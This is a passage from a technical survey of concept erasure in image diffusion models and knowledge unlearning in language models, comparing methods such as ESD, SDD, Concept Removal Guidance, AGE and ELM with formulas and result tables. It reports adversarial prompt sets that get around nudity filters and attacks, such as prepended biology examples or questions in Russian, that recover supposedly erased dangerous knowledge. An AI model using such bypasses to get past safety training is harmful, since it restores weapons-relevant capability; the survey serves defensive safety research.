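λ is an overall multiplier, equal to 1 in the exact derivation. The fraction is the odds that the concept is present, which are about 0.01 when the probability is 1 percent, 1 at 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent.

The method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, estimates this probability without a separate classifier. It starts with a guess and updates it after each denoising step. The probability rises if the new latent is closer to what the concept prediction implied than to what the no-prompt prediction did, and otherwise it normally falls.

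Koulischer and colleagues' method reproduced the wanted distribution on one-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians with exact probabilities, while a fixed strength failed completely. They also removed single classes from models of handwritten digits and small photographs. When they set both methods to remove nearly all of the unwanted class, theirs preserved image quality and the balance among the other classes better than a fixed strength.

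Their evidence on Stable Diffusion is more limited. They used five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", which usually produces an egg. When they set the unwanted concept to something unrelated, such as a skyline, fixed negative guidance still altered the breakfast, while the dynamic version left it almost unchanged. They tuned the settings separately for each prompt and didn't use a classifier to check that the unwanted objects had disappeared.

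Chang and colleagues point out a weakness when concepts overlap. If P(c | x) is 0.5 for an image that does show the concept, the formula only halves its weight. They propose another strength, which shrinks from 1 toward 0 as the concept prediction and the no-prompt prediction move apart:

2 exp(−τ‖d‖²) / [1 + exp(−τ‖d‖²)]

where τ sets how quickly it shrinks. This limits the push on images far from the concept without estimating a probability.

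In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticize using the odds to set the strength. When the probability is near 1, a small error in it changes the strength a lot. The odds are 49 at 98 percent and 99 at 99 percent, so programmers have to cap the value. With free-form prompts, though, Choi and colleagues more often found that the estimated probability never got close to 1 and the method barely subtracted anything. Making the estimate react more strongly removed more nudity but left some ordinary pictures blurred or oversaturated. Capping the strength reduced this damage, but at the tightest cap the success rate of one set of attack prompts rose from 14 to 39 percent.

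Their alternative doesn't require a probability. Let q be the user's prompt and c the unwanted concept. At each step, Concept Removal Guidance computes

‖ε(z, q) − ε(z)‖² − ‖ε(z, q) − ε(z, c)‖²

This is large when the prompt has a strong effect and its prediction is close to the one for the unwanted concept. A weighted sum over the steps so far, plus a term that estimates the finished image, gives a presence score. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it subtracts d with strength

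(score − threshold) / (k‖d‖²)

where k is the weight of the term for the finished image. This is the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score down to the threshold. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiplied the strength by 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because this removed the concept more reliably.

The nudity removal tests used prompts designed to get around such defenses. The table gives the share of prompts in each of three sets that still produced unsafe images. The FID compares 1,000 images for ordinary captions with the original model's images, so it isn't comparable with the earlier FIDs for ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

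| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | |
| Fixed negative guidance | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| ESD | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 53.4 |

Concept Removal Guidance blocked the most attacks in two of the three sets and changed ordinary images least, though it took 4.8 seconds per image instead of 3.2. Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where it tied with Dynamic Negative Guidance on the MMA-Diffusion prompts and changed ordinary images slightly more. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed Concept Removal Guidance, and it uses that paper's own adaptation of Dynamic Negative Guidance, which needed changes to work with text prompts.

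Concept Removal Guidance can also handle two concepts by correcting for one and then the other. Each concept has its own score, so the method doesn't have to apply one fixed strength to a combined direction. Removing violence and nudity together raised the unsafe share on P4D only from 2.6 to 4.6 percent, though FID worsened to 43.2.

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, subtract distributions instead of dividing them. With p⁺ for wanted images and p⁻ for unwanted ones, their target is

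(1 + β) p⁺(x) − β p⁻(x)

This adds up to one but can be negative for some images, so it isn't always a distribution either. The paper proves, under some regularity conditions, that a flow-matching sampler starting from ordinary noise almost never enters the negative regions. Wherever the sampler does arrive, its density equals the formula exactly. The strength of the subtraction again depends on the image:

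βr / [(1 + β) − βr], where r = p⁻ / p⁺

Assume that p⁺ covers all images and p⁻ covers only images of the concept. If β/(1 + β) equals the concept's share of all images, the result is Dynamic Negative Guidance with λ = 1. A larger β subtracts more of the concept than p⁺ contains.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 15.2 to 6.3 percent. The starting model had already been fine-tuned toward safe images. Liao and colleagues also trained a second adapter to produce unsafe images, using paired safe and unsafe prompts from an existing dataset, so the experiment needed much more than a concept name.

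### Adaptive strengths in training

These methods all adjust the strength while generating an image. No one appears to have used a varying strength to build the training targets for erasing a concept. Gandikota and colleagues use a fixed η, and Polowczyk and colleagues also train with a fixed strength and adapt only the sampling. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) concentrates training on particular denoising steps but keeps the strength at 1. The nearest example is *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), which trains a generator toward a difference of two distributions, but it does so to strengthen a wanted class and uses real data.

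Trying it would add little to ESD, which already computes both frozen predictions at every step. Early in training, the student's latents for the unwanted prompt would show the concept clearly, so the odds would be very large and need a cap. As the student stopped generating the concept, the odds would fall toward zero and the target would approach the frozen model's no-prompt prediction.

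## Matching a neutral prediction instead of a subtracted one

A subtracted target can overshoot, and a simple way to avoid this is to stop at the prediction the model makes with no prompt. Kim and colleagues do so in Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD). For an unwanted concept c, the loss is

‖student(z, c) − stopgrad[student(z)]‖²

Both predictions come from the student. The stopgrad marker makes the optimizer treat the no-prompt prediction as a constant. Without it, the student could also lower the loss by producing more nudity when it gets no prompt.

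SDD trains only the cross-attention layers. A second copy of the network supplies the latents z by partly generating an image for the unwanted concept, and the student trains on them. The copy starts with the same weights as the student. After each step, its new weights are an average of 99.9 percent its old weights and 0.1 percent the student's. Because the copy lags behind the student, it keeps producing the unwanted concept for longer, which gives the student more to train on. After 1,500 steps, the averaged copy becomes the finished model.

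### Why the guidance scale stops mattering

Sampling guidance multiplies the push in an ESD target. If an SDD model matches its neutral target perfectly, guidance has nothing to multiply:

ε(z) + α [ε(z, c) − ε(z)] = ε(z) + α · 0 = ε(z)

If the predictions match perfectly, the result is the same at α = 1 and α = 7.5. A real model doesn't match perfectly, and guidance multiplies the remaining gap, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.075 at α = 7.5. The cancellation applies only to the prompt used in training. SDD trains on the word "nudity", so the loss doesn't directly constrain the prediction for a prompt such as "Japan body".

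### The nudity tests and the dispute over layers

Kim and colleagues also tested ESD-u with prompts of that form. At η = 3, a classifier rated 43.30 percent of ESD-u's images unsafe, about three times the share for ESD-x. This result contradicted Gandikota and colleagues, who had recommended ESD-u for nudity because nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

The contradiction mostly disappears in a later paper by the same team. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different figure for ESD-u on the same kind of prompts.

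| Method | Rated unsafe, 2023 | Rated unsafe, 2024 | Exposed body parts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.18% | 74.18% | 32.14% |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% | 14.32% | 2.98% |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | | 11.30% | 2.00% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 43.30% | 4.44% | 0.48% |
| SDD | 1.68% | 2.78% | 0.60% |

The 2023 result seems more likely to come from a faulty or differently configured ESD-u run than from the prompts. The prompts contain the word "body", so the cross-attention layers could matter more than they do for prompts that never mention bodies. But the 2024 prompts have the same form, and the figures for the original model and ESD-x didn't change. The 2024 figures also agree with Gandikota and colleagues' own tests, in which ESD-u removed more nudity than ESD-x.

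The classifier also rates merely suggestive images as unsafe, and a separate detector found exposed body parts in only 32 percent of the original images. By the detector's measure, ESD-u at η = 3 did slightly better than SDD. But SDD changed ordinary images less, with an FID of 17.4, compared with 18.5 for ESD-u at η = 3 and 16.6 for the original model.

SDD removed most nudity by training only the cross-attention layers. Kim and colleagues suspect that ESD-x falls short because of its subtracted target. In their 2023 training curves, ESD's share of unsafe images stopped falling after about 500 steps, while SDD's kept falling until about 2,000.

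SDD can also remove several concepts at once. At each step, the averaged copy generates a latent for one randomly chosen concept, and the student then trains with a prompt that lists all the concepts. When removing 20 concepts together, SDD outperformed ESD-x on a broader set of risky prompts, as it had on the "body" prompts. The share of inappropriate images on the broader set fell from 24.4 percent to 5.0 percent with SDD and to 13.0 percent with ESD-x. SDD's images matched ordinary captions slightly less well than ESD-x's did.

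### The averaged copy kept the image quality

The student removes a concept quickly but then loses other things. When Kim and colleagues erased the painter Thomas Kinkade, the student's images lost his style within 300 steps, then moved far from the original scene with more training. The averaged copy needed about 1,000 steps to remove most of the style, but still drew the countryside the prompt asked for. For "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the student ended up producing photographs of sunflowers, while the averaged copy still produced paintings. In some runs the student went on to generate geometric patterns or plain backgrounds.

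This evidence consists of sample images, without measurements of either model's quality. The two models may also differ partly because the averaged copy has changed less. The average keeps 99.9 percent of its previous value at each step, so the original weights still make up about 22 percent of it after 1,500 steps. The discussion of collapse covers how such moving copies behave in general.

### Replacing the word with a learned token

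Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper keeps the neutral target but changes how a person specifies the concept. A word such as "nudity" may not cover everything that people find objectionable, and "Vincent van Gogh" can mean a portrait of the man as well as his style. Their method, human feedback inversion, starts by generating 1,000 images of the concept, some of which people rate or rank. A small network learns to predict these judgments and scores all the images. The method then uses the 50 highest-scoring images to learn an artificial word, a single vector in the model's text input, that makes the model generate similar ones. SDD then removes this artificial word instead of the real one.

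With the artificial word learned from human ratings, the share of unsafe "body" images fell from 2.78 to 0.28 percent. Learning the word without ratings lowered it only to about 2 percent, so most of the gain came from the ratings. Collecting them for nudity took five people three hours, which is little work, but they are new data, which plain SDD doesn't need. The learned word also reduced ESD-u's unsafe share from 4.44 to 0.80 percent at η = 3.

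### Mapping the concept to a substitute

Kumari and colleagues replace the empty prompt with an anchor, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". Each training example has a cat picture generated by the model, with noise added, and two prompts, such as "a cute little cat" and "a cute little Grumpy Cat". The student learns to make the same prediction for the second prompt as for the first. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", this training can also disturb how the model draws ordinary cats, so a second loss keeps training the student on cat pictures with plain cat prompts. The procedure takes 100 steps, or about five minutes.

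Kumari and colleagues also used the method to stop the model from copying memorized pictures. As anchors, they used paraphrases of the prompt that triggered the copy. The share of near-copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent over eight triggering prompts. Their edited models had an average FID of 16.99, compared with 16.35 for the original.

After Kumari and colleagues erased van Gogh's style, the model could still generate *The Starry Night* when prompted with its title. One likely reason is that the student had trained only on noisy pictures of the anchor, in this case ordinary paintings. When they trained it on noisy pictures of the unwanted concept instead, as SDD does, it stopped reproducing the famous paintings too. This version did slightly better on styles and somewhat worse on characters.

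Anchors are harder to choose for some concepts than for others. Kim and colleagues object that it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". The choice can be awkward even for a named character. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) maps SpongeBob to "sponge" when it runs Kumari and colleagues' method as a baseline.

A practical way to get a neutral prompt for violence is to delete the violent part, so that "a violent street protest" becomes "a street protest". If the prompt contains only the unwanted concept, this leaves an empty prompt, which is SDD's neutral target. *TEA* (2026) tests such deletions for nudity, turning "naked woman standing at the beach" into "woman standing at the beach". Attacks on the edited model succeeded 2.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.1 percent when the anchor prompts named safe clothing. However, *TEA* uses anchors to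 define what counts as safe and doesn't train the model to reproduce them, so the result may not carry over to Kumari and colleagues' loss.

Kumari and colleagues tried a similar deletion by mapping "kids with guns" to "kids". The edited model drew only kids when given the full prompt. The similarity of these pictures to the word "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" hardly changed. The model drew kids and guns much as before when a prompt named only one of them.

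For objects, *Differential Vector Erasure* always uses the parent category as the anchor if there is a clear one, and otherwise a clearly different member of the same category. The choice of anchor hardly mattered for Kumari and colleagues, who found that "British shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, both worked for Grumpy Cat. Larger comparisons have since found that it can matter a great deal.

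### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others. They took 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and erased one class at a time by mapping it to the empty prompt. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of every class and measured how often an image classifier's top five labels included the right one. They recorded the results as a graph with concepts as nodes, where each arrow shows how much erasing one concept lowered this accuracy for another.

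Most of the large drops were in concepts closely related to the erased one. Erasing "English springer" made the model much worse at drawing other dog breeds but had little effect on most vehicles and buildings. The effects were also asymmetric, since erasing A could hurt B more than erasing B hurt A. Two classes, oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. The original model already drew both unreliably.

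They then erased the same concepts with seven different anchors each:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but barely erased anything.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- A parent category still harmed related concepts and erased a little less.
- A close relative preserved the most, as when "garbage truck" became "moving van".

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using ten concepts and five types of anchor. Sibling concepts that share a parent category with the unwanted concept but lack its defining features gave the best balance. Both studies are evidence against the rule of trying the parent category first.

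Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for the anchor during training. For an unwanted concept c and a candidate anchor a, it computes

‖student(c) − frozen(a)‖² + λ ‖student(a) − frozen(a)‖²

At every step, AGE first adjusts the anchor to increase this sum, then adjusts the student to decrease it. The first term is small for a synonym, so increasing it moves the search away from synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that training has already disturbed, which are usually close neighbors of c. When the student then reduces the sum, it learns to treat c as a and repairs the damage to a.

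The anchor can be a mixture of several words. AGE combines the text vectors of the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the unwanted concept and favors mixtures dominated by a few of them. Restricting the mixture to close entries matters because the first term alone would favor an anchor as far from the concept as possible.

In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten object classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated this with four different selections. A class counts as recognized if it is among the classifier's top five predictions.

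| Method | Erased classes no longer recognized | Other classes still recognized | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 96.8% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

AGE also found anchors for nudity, a concept for which a person might struggle to name one. It chose "model", "drawing" and "toy" at different points in training. With AGE, 1.5 percent of 4,703 test images still showed exposed body parts, compared with 2.4 percent for ESD and 9.3 percent for Kumari and colleagues' method.

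These results depend on the vocabulary that AGE searches. The object test used the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include the classes that the test checks for damage. AGE protects whatever it picks as an anchor, so this may have helped its score. In one of the four tasks, switching to a list of 3,000 common English words lowered preservation from 94.4 to 85.4 percent, still far above ESD's 56.1. A list written by ChatGPT preserved the most but erased only 42 percent, because it included near-synonyms of "church" such as "chapel" and "shrine".

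The advantage shrank when Bui and colleagues erased 25 classes at once. With the ImageNet names, AGE erased less than ESD (66 percent compared with 78) but preserved more (92 percent compared with 72). With common English words, it was only about two points better than ESD on each measure.

### What the choice of target decides

In the earlier numerical example, the frozen model predicted 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 for the unwanted concept. Suppose that it also predicts 0.4 for an anchor. If the student learns each target exactly and its no-prompt prediction stays at 0.2, the results are:

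| Target | Value | After guidance at α = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted, η = 1 | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Anchor | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Training toward a subtracted prediction pushes the model past its neutral prediction, and guidance pushes it further still. A neutral target stops at what the model would draw with no prompt. If the target is instead the prediction for an anchor prompt, guidance works as usual, and the user gets the picture that the anchor prompt would have produced. An anchor therefore keeps more of the user's meaning, but it can also keep more of the unwanted concept.

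The 2024 tests on van Gogh's style show this tradeoff. Every prompt asked for "a painting of" some object in his style. One classifier predicted the most likely of ten artists, and another labeled whether the image looked like a photograph. The anchor method in these tests is Unified Concept Editing, which changes the attention weights directly so that van Gogh's name acts like the word "art".

| Method | Target | Still classified as van Gogh | Looks like a photograph |
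|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 95.9% | 2.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | Anchor | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| ESD-x, η = 1 | Subtracted | 45.0% | 15.9% |
| SDD | Neutral | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| SDD with a learned token | Neutral | 9.5% | 5.1% |

SDD removed more of the style than ESD-x although its target is less extreme, possibly because the methods also differ in other ways. But SDD also turned a quarter of the requested paintings into photographs, while the anchor method kept nearly all of them as paintings and left most of them recognizable as van Gogh's. The learned token largely prevented the change to photographs for van Gogh, but for Edward Hopper, whose style is realistic, 28 percent of the images still looked like photographs.

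## Contrasting two prompts to the same language model

The subtraction in ESD carries over to language models, where it works on next-token probabilities. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied classifier-free guidance to text with the formula

log p̂(x | c) = log p(x) + γ [log p(x | c) − log p(x)] + constant

Here x is a possible next token, c is the prompt, and γ plays the same role as α in an image generator. All the probabilities also depend on the text written so far. Unlike an image model, a language model doesn't need training with blanked-out prompts to make the unconditional prediction. Its training text could begin anywhere, so deleting the prompt from its input is enough.

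Guidance at γ = 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on a passage-completion test from 73.6 to 81.3 percent. On arithmetic problems, mild guidance improved the answers but strong guidance made them worse. Guidance also nearly doubles the computation, since every token needs two predictions.

Sanchez and colleagues also replaced the empty prompt with a negative prompt c̄:

log p̂(x | c, c̄) = log p(x | c̄) + γ [log p(x | c) − log p(x | c̄)] + constant

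This is still a correction during sampling. ELM, the method for removing knowledge from language models, trains a similar contrast into the weights.

### The model as its own classifier

ELM adds two different prefixes to the same passage. One says that a specialist in, for example, bioweapons wrote the text, and the other says that a novice with no knowledge of the subject did. Gandikota and colleagues want a text X to become rarer the more it looks like the expert's work:

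P_new(X) ∝ P(X) [P(novice | X) / P(expert | X)]^η

As with images, Bayes' rule removes the need for a separate classifier. P(novice | X) equals P(X | novice) P(novice) / P(X), and the same holds for the expert. Dividing one by the other cancels P(X), and P(novice) / P(expert) is the same for every text. What remains is the ratio of the probabilities that the model gives the text after each prefix. Applied to one token at a time, this gives the target:

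p_new(x) ∝ p(x) [p(x | novice) / p(x | expert)]^η

The model classifies the text by predicting it better after one prefix than after the other. Suppose a token has a probability of 80 percent after the expert prefix and 10 percent after the novice prefix. If both kinds of author were equally likely beforehand, seeing that token would make the author 89 percent likely to be an expert.

The target combines three frozen predictions because p(x) comes from the passage with no prefix. If the expert prediction replaced p(x), the formula would be the negative-prompt formula with γ = η.

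### Four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. A is a technical term that a specialist would use, B and C are ordinary words, and D hardly ever fits. At η = 1, the target is as follows:

| Token | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 50% | 5 | 54.4% |
| C | 19.9% | 9.99% | 35% | 3.5 | 25.3% |
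| D | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% | 500 | 18.1% |

Multiplying each no-prefix probability by its ratio gives 0.0625, 1.5, 0.697 and 0.5. These add up to 2.76, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The target almost eliminates the expert's term, as intended, but it also makes D about 180 times more likely than before, because the number in D's denominator is tiny. If the expert prediction for D were 0.02 percent instead of 0.01, D's share of the target would fall from 18 to 10 percent. Training does little to make such small probabilities accurate, since an error of a hundredth of a percentage point hardly affects a language model's ordinary predictions. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many have probabilities this small.

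Unlike the image formula, this one always defines a proper distribution, because the vocabulary is finite and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. The distribution can still be unreasonable, since at η = 2, D would receive 96 percent of the probability.

Gandikota and colleagues settled on η = 500. With this value, if one token's ratio is 1 percent higher than another's, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 145. Taken literally, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, and the no-prefix prediction hardly matters. Lower values of η erased less but also reduced performance on general tests less.

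### Plausibility thresholds

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran into the same problem when they divided a large model's probabilities by a small model's to get better writing. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the large model assigned the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so the token scored higher than the correct continuation, "1961".

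Their remedy is a plausibility threshold. A token stays in the running only if

p(x) ≥ α · (probability of the most likely token)

where p is the large model's prediction and α is usually 0.1. Every other token gets a probability of zero, whatever its ratio. Applied to the no-prefix column of the four-token example, the threshold is 5 percent. This excludes D, and A, B and C then receive 2.8, 66.4 and 30.9 percent.

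The threshold also protects easy predictions. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99 percent, so its ratio is close to one and a worse token could have a higher one. The threshold prevents this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate.

This protection can backfire when the goal is to remove knowledge. If the frozen model gives the unwanted token 95 percent, no other token can reach the threshold of 9.5 percent, and the target becomes the unwanted token with certainty. Basing the threshold on the novice prediction would usually avoid this, but in the four-token example it would no longer exclude D, since D's 5 percent is exactly a tenth of B's 50 percent.

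Thresholds have made only a modest difference in some later work. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a threshold with guidance to make Llama 3.1 8B follow a developer's instructions more closely. The pass rate on conversations designed to distract the model rose from 63.3 to as much as 78.8 percent, mostly because of the guidance. But the threshold can also produce most of the gain, since a strict one by itself pushes a model toward always choosing its most likely token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) therefore compares contrastive decoding with sampling that uses the threshold and no contrast, and calls the gains credited to the contrast spurious.

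ELM's formula has no threshold. What keeps the student's text readable, at least in small models, is an additional loss.

### How ELM trains the student

ELM's total loss is a weighted sum of three parts.

The erasure loss uses forget text. The frozen model reads each passage with the expert prefix, with the novice prefix and with no prefix, and the three predictions together give the target for each token. The student reads the passage without a prefix, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction and the target. The student therefore learns to write like the novice without needing the novice prefix.

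The retain loss uses passages on other subjects, and its target is the frozen model's ordinary prediction. ELM therefore needs both forget text and retain text from outside sources, and only its targets require no new data.

The fluency loss trains the student on text generated with the ELM formula. Generation starts from a prompt about the unwanted subject, followed by a stock reply that calls the subject harmful and suggests talking about something more fun. The student learns to predict the text generated after that reply, which teaches it to change the subject in readable sentences.

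Gandikota and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on a few early layers because previous research had traced factual recall to the early and middle parts of language models. On Zephyr-7B, layers 4 to 7 worked best. The adapter has rank 4, so the change to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices that share a dimension of only 4. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. Training all the weights in the chosen layers removed slightly more biosecurity knowledge, but the general knowledge score fell to 45.2 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for the adapter.

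### Results on dangerous knowledge

The main tests use multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, measures general knowledge. Each question in both benchmarks has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25 percent on average. Each cell gives the score before and after ELM.

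| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7% | 44.3 → 27.2% | 58.5 → 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 → 33.3% | 45.3 → 26.6% | 62.1 → 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2% | 46.7 → 27.2% | 63.7 → 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 → 33.7% | 54.8 → 28.2% | 77.7 → 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1% | 61.8 → 27.1% | 80.8 → 78.4% |

The method also worked well on larger models. Qwen2.5-32B started with far more biosecurity knowledge than Zephyr but ended only a few points above it, and its MMLU score fell by 2.4 points.

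To check fluency, Gandikota and colleagues had a different language model compute the perplexity of the students' answers about the erased subjects. Zephyr's perplexity rose from 6.0 to 10.9 with ELM, and to 24.8 with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an older method that pushes the model's internal activations toward random values on text about those subjects. But fluent text can still make no sense. When asked what a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus does in cancer, the ELM model suggested a more carefree topic and then rambled about computer viruses and video games. This was a medical question, so the student had also learned to avoid legitimate biology.

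Removing or replacing parts of the loss in Zephyr shows what each contributes:

| Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
| No erasure loss | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| Random erasure targets | 57.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 10.9 |
| No retain loss | 24.3% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 29.8 |

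Without retain text, the student loses its general knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge. The retain loss doesn't need much weight, though. For Llama 3 8B, half the usual weight was enough to keep its MMLU score at 61 percent.

The random targets test whether the contrast between expert and novice matters. It clearly matters for biosecurity, where random targets left most of the knowledge in place. In cybersecurity, random targets worked almost as well as the real ones, so the low score there is only weak evidence that the contrast helps.

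Without the fluency loss, Zephyr answered questions about the erased subjects with gibberish. Targets that favor rare tokens, like D in the example, may partly explain this. The two largest models didn't need this loss. Leaving it out changed perplexity from 4.8 to 5.1 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.8 to 4.3 for Llama 3 70B, and both models scored slightly higher on MMLU. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models classify text more precisely, which would improve the targets. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't measure how well each model distinguishes the two kinds of author.

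### Who's Harry Potter

An earlier method makes the contrast with a second model instead of a second prompt. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama-2-7B Chat to predict what it would have predicted if it had never seen the Harry Potter books. Removing the books from its training was impractical, but adding more of them was easy. They trained a copy further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, which produced a "reinforced" model even more inclined to write about Hogwarts. They then subtracted what this extra training had added to the logits v:

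v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of tokens that the extra training made more likely and leaves the other scores unchanged. The formula uses α = 5.

This contrast barely worked on its own. It had no effect on simple prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", because the original model was almost certain of the answer and further training couldn't raise the answer's probability much. The formula can also lower the logit of the wrong name. Suppose the baseline logits are 10 for "Ron" and 9 for "Hermione", and the reinforced model reverses them. The formula lowers "Hermione" to 4 and leaves "Ron" at 10, so the model still answers "Ron", as in the books.

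Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They replaced these terms in the books, ran the original model on the altered text, and used its predictions as v_baseline in the formula. They then trained the student on the original text to predict the token with the highest generic logit. The probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 percent to zero within 120 training steps.

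On 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on common benchmarks dropped by at most about 2.6 points. The dictionary alone could match this familiarity score, but with larger drops on the benchmarks. So the contrast contributed something, although most of the effect came from the dictionary. The method needs the books, the synthetic discussions and GPT-4's knowledge of the series, so it relies on outside data even more than ELM does.

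Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They released the model so that others could look for more, and later evidence suggests that much of the knowledge remained. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than they reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that a model that had supposedly forgotten the series still explained who Harry Potter and Dumbledore are when asked in Russian.

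Multiple-choice questions are also revealing, because the model only has to recognize the answer. Gandikota and colleagues used them to compare the released model with ELM, which they had trained on 3,000 excerpts from the novels.

| Model | Harry Potter questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B Chat | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6% | 43.1% |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% |

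ELM removed much more and did less damage to general knowledge, but it still scored 13 points above chance.

### ELM in later comparisons

Independent tests are less favorable to ELM than its own paper. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared the released ELM models with four other methods. It added 100 safe but expert-level biology questions close to the dangerous ones, and tried several attacks that put misleading text or earlier conversation before a question. The table gives the biology results for ELM, RMU and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), including the highest score any attack achieved on the dangerous questions.

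| Model and method | Dangerous questions | Under attack | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | | 60.1% | 100% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | | 58.7% | 98% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |

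On Llama 3, ELM preserved more general knowledge and more nearby safe knowledge than any of the other four methods. Even so, the model's accuracy on the safe questions fell by half, which barely affects its MMLU score because few MMLU questions are about microbiology. On Zephyr, attacks recovered more dangerous knowledge from the ELM model than from a model trained with any other method. RMU resisted the attacks best on both models, but on Llama 3 it also severely damaged the rest of the model's knowledge.

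Gandikota and colleagues had found ELM highly resistant to attack. Even 5,000 steps of automated prompt search failed to make the model write at length about dangerous subjects. The results may differ because choosing among four answers is easier for a model than writing a long one.

Zephyr's scores also recovered without any attack. When Diamant and colleagues put ordinary biology questions and answers before each dangerous question, the ELM model's accuracy rose from 26.6 to 55.8 percent. Its accuracy on safe questions rose from 28 to 93 percent when the examples were other safe expert questions. The knowledge was evidently still there, and the low scores partly reflected whether the model would engage with a question without examples. The other methods showed no recovery of this kind. The effect was much weaker for ELM on Llama 3, where ordinary biology examples raised accuracy on the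 dangerous questions only from 33.2 to 39.1 percent.

Newer methods do only slightly better than ELM on the standard questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tested ELM on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. ELM came within 1.5 points of their method on both biosecurity and cybersecurity, though further training on some of the forget text brought back more knowledge with ELM than with their method.

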